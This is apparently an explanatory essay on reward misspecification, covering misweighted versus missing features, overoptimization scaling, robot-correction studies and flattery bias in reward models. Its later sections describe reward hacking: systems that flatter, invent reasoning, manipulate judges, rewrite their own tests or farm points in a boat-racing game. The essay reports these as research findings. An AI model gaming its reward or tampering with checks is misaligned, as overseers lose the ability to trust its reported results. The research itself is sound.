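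Experiments can also predict the course of a failure directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. One way to optimize such a proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The true reward then followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

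Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the coefficient α in its fitted reward curves as reflecting regressional Goodhart and the coefficient β as mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly under strong optimization against them. The paper based this interpretation on measurements of the true reward at several levels of optimization, and did not classify the proxy's error as misweighted or wrong-feature.

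## Whether the label helps to find and repair a fault

Once a designer has settled on a list of features, they can repair a misweighting by changing the weights and a wrong-feature error by adding a new feature. But nobody can look up the true reward to see which error occurred, so the designer needs other evidence to decide which repair to try.

The clearest evidence of a missing feature is a pair of outcomes that match on every listed feature but that people value differently. Suppose a city scores traffic plans by commute time and harsh accelerations, and two plans both give 20 minutes and 6 accelerations. If residents consistently prefer one of them, perhaps because it leaves larger gaps between cars, no weights on the two features can explain the preference. No other formula that uses only those features can either, because it would give both plans the same score.

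A second kind of evidence is a set of judgements that no single set of weights can satisfy. Residents with a 20-minute commute might accept 2 more minutes to avoid one acceleration, while residents with a 40-minute commute refuse the same trade. A weighted sum of commute time and accelerations gives both trades the same value. The city may then need to add the square of commute time as a feature, which it can calculate without a new sensor.

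Both kinds of evidence are the same in every basis, because two plans that match on all the listed features also match on any mixture of them. In practice, people are inconsistent, so an odd judgement may just be a mistake.

### Corrections that no weights explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, designed a test for a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. The test has four steps:

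1. The robot works out how the push changes its planned path, and what feature values the new path has.
2. It finds the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values.
3. It compares the two pushes. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, the extra effort probably served a purpose that the list leaves out.
4. It estimates the probability that the listed features explain the push, and scales the change in its weights accordingly.

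The comparison in step 3 gives a confidence of

k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose the only feature is height above the table, and someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. The squared size of this push is 25. A push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, and its squared size is 9, so the difference is 16. If the sideways part had been only 0.5, the difference would have been 0.25 and the confidence 64 times as high.

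In a study with 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that learns from every push. The two did equally well when people corrected a listed feature, but the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the feature was missing from the list. It can't identify the missing feature, but it keeps the robot from changing the wrong weight.

The smallest push that reproduces all the feature values is the same in every basis. But people often change several features by accident, so the researchers ran the test on each feature separately. That version depends on the list of features. The push in the example is an inefficient way to change height alone, but if the list contained a suitable mixture of height and sideways position, the same push would be the most efficient way to change that mixture.

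The researchers also tested a version that learns from complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but distance from the body was not one of the robot's listed features. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every set of weights. From another, some paths also stayed away from a laptop, and distance from the laptop was a listed feature. The robot confidently inferred from such a path that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. It mistook the effect of the missing feature for a weight on a listed one, as in omitted-variable bias.

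The opposite mistake arose with the cup's distance from the table, which was on the list. The robot added up this distance over the whole path, so the best path would drop to the table at once and then slide along it. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt to minimize this distance, though all 12 together pointed to the right weights. One could also say that people wanted a smooth descent, which the list didn't measure.

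Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describe another source of confusion. A robot may have a feature for something people care about but have learned it badly from too few examples. The repair is then to collect more data about that feature rather than adding a new feature. They also warn that the more rewards a list of features can express, the easier it is to explain any single correction. Only varied corrections can show that no single set of weights explains them all.

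### Questions about neglected features

Even with a complete list, behaviour can leave a weight undetermined. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may pass the laptop at varying distances because the distance doesn't matter, or because keeping the cup level takes all their attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a demonstrated path as proportional to

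exp(a₁w₁φ₁ + a₂w₂φ₂ + … + aₖwₖφₖ)

where each φ is a feature's total over the path, w is its weight, and a is the person's attention to it. The demonstrations reveal only the product of attention and weight. A weight of 2 with an attention of 0.1 predicts the same paths as a weight of 0.2 with an attention of 1, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate indifference from inattention.

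To find neglected features, the method therefore measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which a program either optimizes or ignores the feature. A language model helps rule out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the features it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests demonstrations that take them into account.

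Which features the robot asks about can depend on the list of features it is given. Suppose three demonstrations pass 40, 60 and 80 centimetres from the laptop and 80, 60 and 40 centimetres from the person. Both distances vary widely, so the robot asks about both. If the list contained the sum and difference of the distances instead, the sum would be 120 every time, and the robot would ask only about the difference. The method also assumes that the features' variances are independent given which features the person optimized, and this may hold for one list but not the other.

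In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with questions that ask a person to choose between two simulated paths. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero, and starts afresh on the neglected ones. It then asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.

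The researchers simulated two tasks, carrying coffee and carrying a kitchen utensil near a stove. Each task had four relevant and four irrelevant features, and the robot began with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest. Across all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the new method beat standard questioning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

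In a study with 12 people, the learned reward improved when learning started from the corrected beliefs, and also when people were told which feature to consider. Doing both improved it by more than the sum of the two separate improvements. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study tested the questions but not whether the robot could detect the neglected feature itself.

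Asking about one feature at a time also has a drawback. In simulations where only one feature was neglected, questions that told people to consider only that feature helped at first, but the results later declined. The answers contained no information about how to trade that feature off against the others, and a weight matters only relative to other weights. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature.

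All these errors are misweightings relative to the list of candidate features, which the method takes as given. The method can show that a listed feature needs attention, but it cannot propose an unlisted one.

### Forgotten lava

A designer's written reward is also evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should interpret a written reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward in a world without lava, and the robot later encounters lava.

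The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. For each possible true reward, it calculates how well the robot's behaviour in the test world would score. That world has no lava, so the true weight on lava doesn't affect the score. Alice's reward is therefore no evidence about that weight, even if she gave lava a weight of zero.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step. A route across one square of lava takes 6 steps, and a detour takes 10. A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava, for −6 points instead of −10. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20, crossing still scores −6 on average, so a robot that maximizes the average crosses too. A robot that considers the worst case compares −26 with −10 and takes the detour. Uncertainty about the weight therefore keeps the robot off the lava only if the robot is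 also cautious, and the same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The robot can avoid lava without a feature called "lava". In a harder test, it received 50 numbers for each square, and their typical values depended on the terrain. Many sets of weights on those numbers fitted Alice's reward in the test world, and some of them penalized lava, so the cautious robot still avoided it. All the methods did much worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target and passed on only the result, partly because the program sometimes classified lava as the target.

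Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the features were amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weights would represent the true reward well. The method can compensate for a weight that the designer forgot, even one on an unnamed mixture of features, but only if the true reward is in or close to the span of the features.

The robot's cautious planning also depends on where each feature's zero is set. Suppose options A and B have values of 2 and 1 on a single feature, whose weight is either −1 or 3. The worst-case rewards are −2 for A and −1 for B, so the robot chooses B. If the designer instead sets the zero at A's value, A's value becomes 0 and B's becomes −1. A's reward is then 0 under either weight and B's worst case is −3, so the robot chooses A. The designer therefore has to fix a reference point, such as the average feature values in the test world.

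*Reward splintering for AI design*, an online essay, suggests looking for rewards that fit the known data equally well but recommend different actions. Suppose people who enjoy a conversation with an AI system both smile and click "happy". Either could be the intended reward, and the choice matters only when one occurs without the other, for example when people smile but leave without clicking.

To measure this, the essay compares maximizing each candidate reward separately with maximizing their average. If one policy scores 10 for clicks and 0 for smiles, and another scores 0 for clicks and 10 for smiles, maximizing the right reward would earn 10. No policy earns more than 5 on the average of the two rewards, so the gap is 5. If a third policy scored 10 on both, there would be no gap, and no one would need to be asked which reward is right.

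This gap depends only on scores, so it is the same under every list of features. But the essay also favours candidates that are simple to express, and whether a reward is simple depends on the features available.

### A repair that assumes one list

Some repairs depend on the list of features because they assume that errors affect one weight at a time. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider two learned rewards that conflict. For instance, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. In one model of such conflicts, each feature's weight has some chance of being corrupted, independently in each source. If corruption is rare, then for each feature at least one source probably has the right weight, so the robot should consider every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.

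The candidates change with the choice of features. Suppose source A gives the reward 3v + u for the highway merge and source B gives v + 2u, where v is the highway speed and u is the ramp speed. The table shows the candidates when the features are v and u, and when they are total speed (v + u) and ramp speed (u).

| Where the weights come from | Features v and u | Features v + u and u |
|---|---|---|
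| Both from A | 3v + u | 3v + u |
| Both from B | v + 2u | v + 2u |
| First from A, second from B | 3v + 2u | 3v + 4u |
| First from B, second from A | v + u | v − u |

If the true reward is v + u, only the first list includes it. The second list instead includes v − u, which penalizes ramp speed although both sources value it. All four candidates in the first list favour merging, but v − u favours waiting on the ramp, by 60 to 10.

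The problem is the assumption of independent errors. With v and u as features, source A has one wrong weight, 3 instead of 1 for v. With total speed and ramp speed as features, its weights are 3 and −2 instead of 1 and 0, so the same mistake makes both weights wrong. Anyone who uses this repair needs a reason to think that errors arise separately in the features on their list, such as different people having estimated the weights.

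Krasheninnikov and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't need this assumption. It mixes the behaviours that the two rewards produce, in varying proportions, and finds rewards that would explain each mixture. Mixing behaviours gives the same averages in any basis. Optimizing any of the resulting rewards gives at least as much true reward as optimizing the worse of the two original rewards.

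But the second method offers less protection. In a simulated kitchen, flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both slightly favour pasta. If the weight for cake is corrupted in one source and the weight for toast in the other, the person may want only pasta. The first method allows for this and saves the flour, but the second allows only for cake and toast, so it makes dough.

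### Criteria and weights for language models

Developers sometimes grade a language model's answers with a rubric, an explicit list of criteria with points for each. If the points are added up, the criteria are features and the points are weights. Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives 2 points for the correct dose and 5 for plain wording. A plain answer with the wrong dose scores 5, while a technical answer with the right dose scores only 2. Changing the points fixes that. If two answers earn all 7 points but only one warns of a dangerous drug interaction, the rubric needs another criterion.

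Broad criteria blur the distinction between misweighted and wrong-feature errors. If a rubric already has a criterion for "safe advice" but the grader applies it badly and overlooks a missing warning, the developer might give the grader clearer instructions or better examples instead of changing the points or adding a criterion.

A learned reward model has no such list, so researchers have to infer what it rewards. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each trait, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove the exaggeration, producing pairs that differed mainly in that trait. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as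 judges.

A strong preference for a trait was not always a fault. The models chose answers with lists in 89.5% of cases, but the reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half the pairs. On average, the traits correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's.

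The training data may explain part of this. When only one of two answers used a list, the labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Whether these errors are wrong weights or wrong features depends on how one describes them. With accuracy and jargon as the features, the reward model gives jargon too much weight. One could also say that it measures whether an answer sounds expert instead of whether it is correct, which would make the feature wrong. Either way, an engineer can train the model on pairs in which the version with more jargon loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for all five traits. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall performance on a standard test of reward models stayed about the same.

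The pattern of disagreements is more informative than the label. Lowering a trait's weight makes the model choose answers that exaggerate the trait less often, so this change can correct pairs where the model wrongly prefers the exaggerated answer, but not pairs where it wrongly prefers the plain one.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the errors in each direction. On average, the model's rate of choosing exaggerated answers differed from people's by 20.5 percentage points before the extra training and 10.0 after it. This gap is the difference between the error rates in the two directions, and the total disagreement is their sum. If the averages cover the same pairs, errors in the more common direction fell from about 30% to 21% of pairs, while errors in the other direction rose from about 9% to 11%.

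Reducing a weight that was too high would have this effect. The remaining errors in the other direction need a different repair, such as adding information about when a list or a technical term suits the question. Some of these errors may be noise, since each human verdict came from only three people.

Reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but often in different cases, so comparing overall rates misses many of their errors. Changing one weight can't remove errors that run about equally in both directions. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in about 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Their errors were mainly towards flattery, so lowering its weight could help more.

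For a neural network, however, the two repairs may involve the same work. An engineer can't simply lower the weight on flattery or add a feature for honesty. Further training can change both the weights and the features inside the network, so the diagnosis mainly affects which examples to collect.

### Sorting failures by where they happen

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. It sorts reward hacking by what the system exploits instead of by how two formulas differ. Either the reward is flawed, or the environment permits something the designers meant to rule out. Designers usually repair a flawed reward by changing it, and a permissive environment by fixing the bug or adding the missing constraint.

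They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the constraints define the task together. In one of their cases, a system that learned to play a boat-racing game for points circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. It hit the same three targets each time they reappeared and scored on average 20% more than human players. The designers could have changed the reward, by rewarding finishing instead of points, or the environment, by stopping the targets from reappearing. More generally, a system that never takes an action behaves the same way whether the designer forbade the action or attached a huge penalty to it.

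*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes four levels of exploitation:

- **Feature level:** the system exaggerates surface traits that raise its score, such as length or flattery.
- **Representation level:** it takes a shortcut that the score can't distinguish from real work, such as guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning.
- **Evaluator level:** it exploits or manipulates the judge.
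- **Environment level:** it tampers with the tests, tools or records that produce the score.

These levels depend only partly on the choice of features. If a coding system rewrites its own tests, that remains true whatever features are chosen, and an engineer knows to protect the test files. The representation level also corresponds to the test for missing features. If a checker receives only final answers, it gives the same score to a valid proof and an invented one with the same answer. Reweighting the checker's inputs cannot separate the two proofs, so it has to examine the reasoning.

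The boundaries between levels are less clear. The paper defines a surface trait as one that correlates with high scores but doesn't cause success, yet length can cause success if the extra words are facts rather than padding. The levels also overlap when an AI judge favours long answers, because a system that writes longer answers is then both exaggerating a surface trait and exploiting the judge.

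In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are similarly cautious, treating the four Goodhart mechanisms as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" because a symptom alone isn't enough to identify its cause. Answers that keep getting longer could come from too much weight on length, from a checker that can't measure accuracy, or from a judge that confuses detail with quality. An engineer can test the first explanation by changing only the length, the second by comparing true and false answers of equal length, and the third by replacing the judge.
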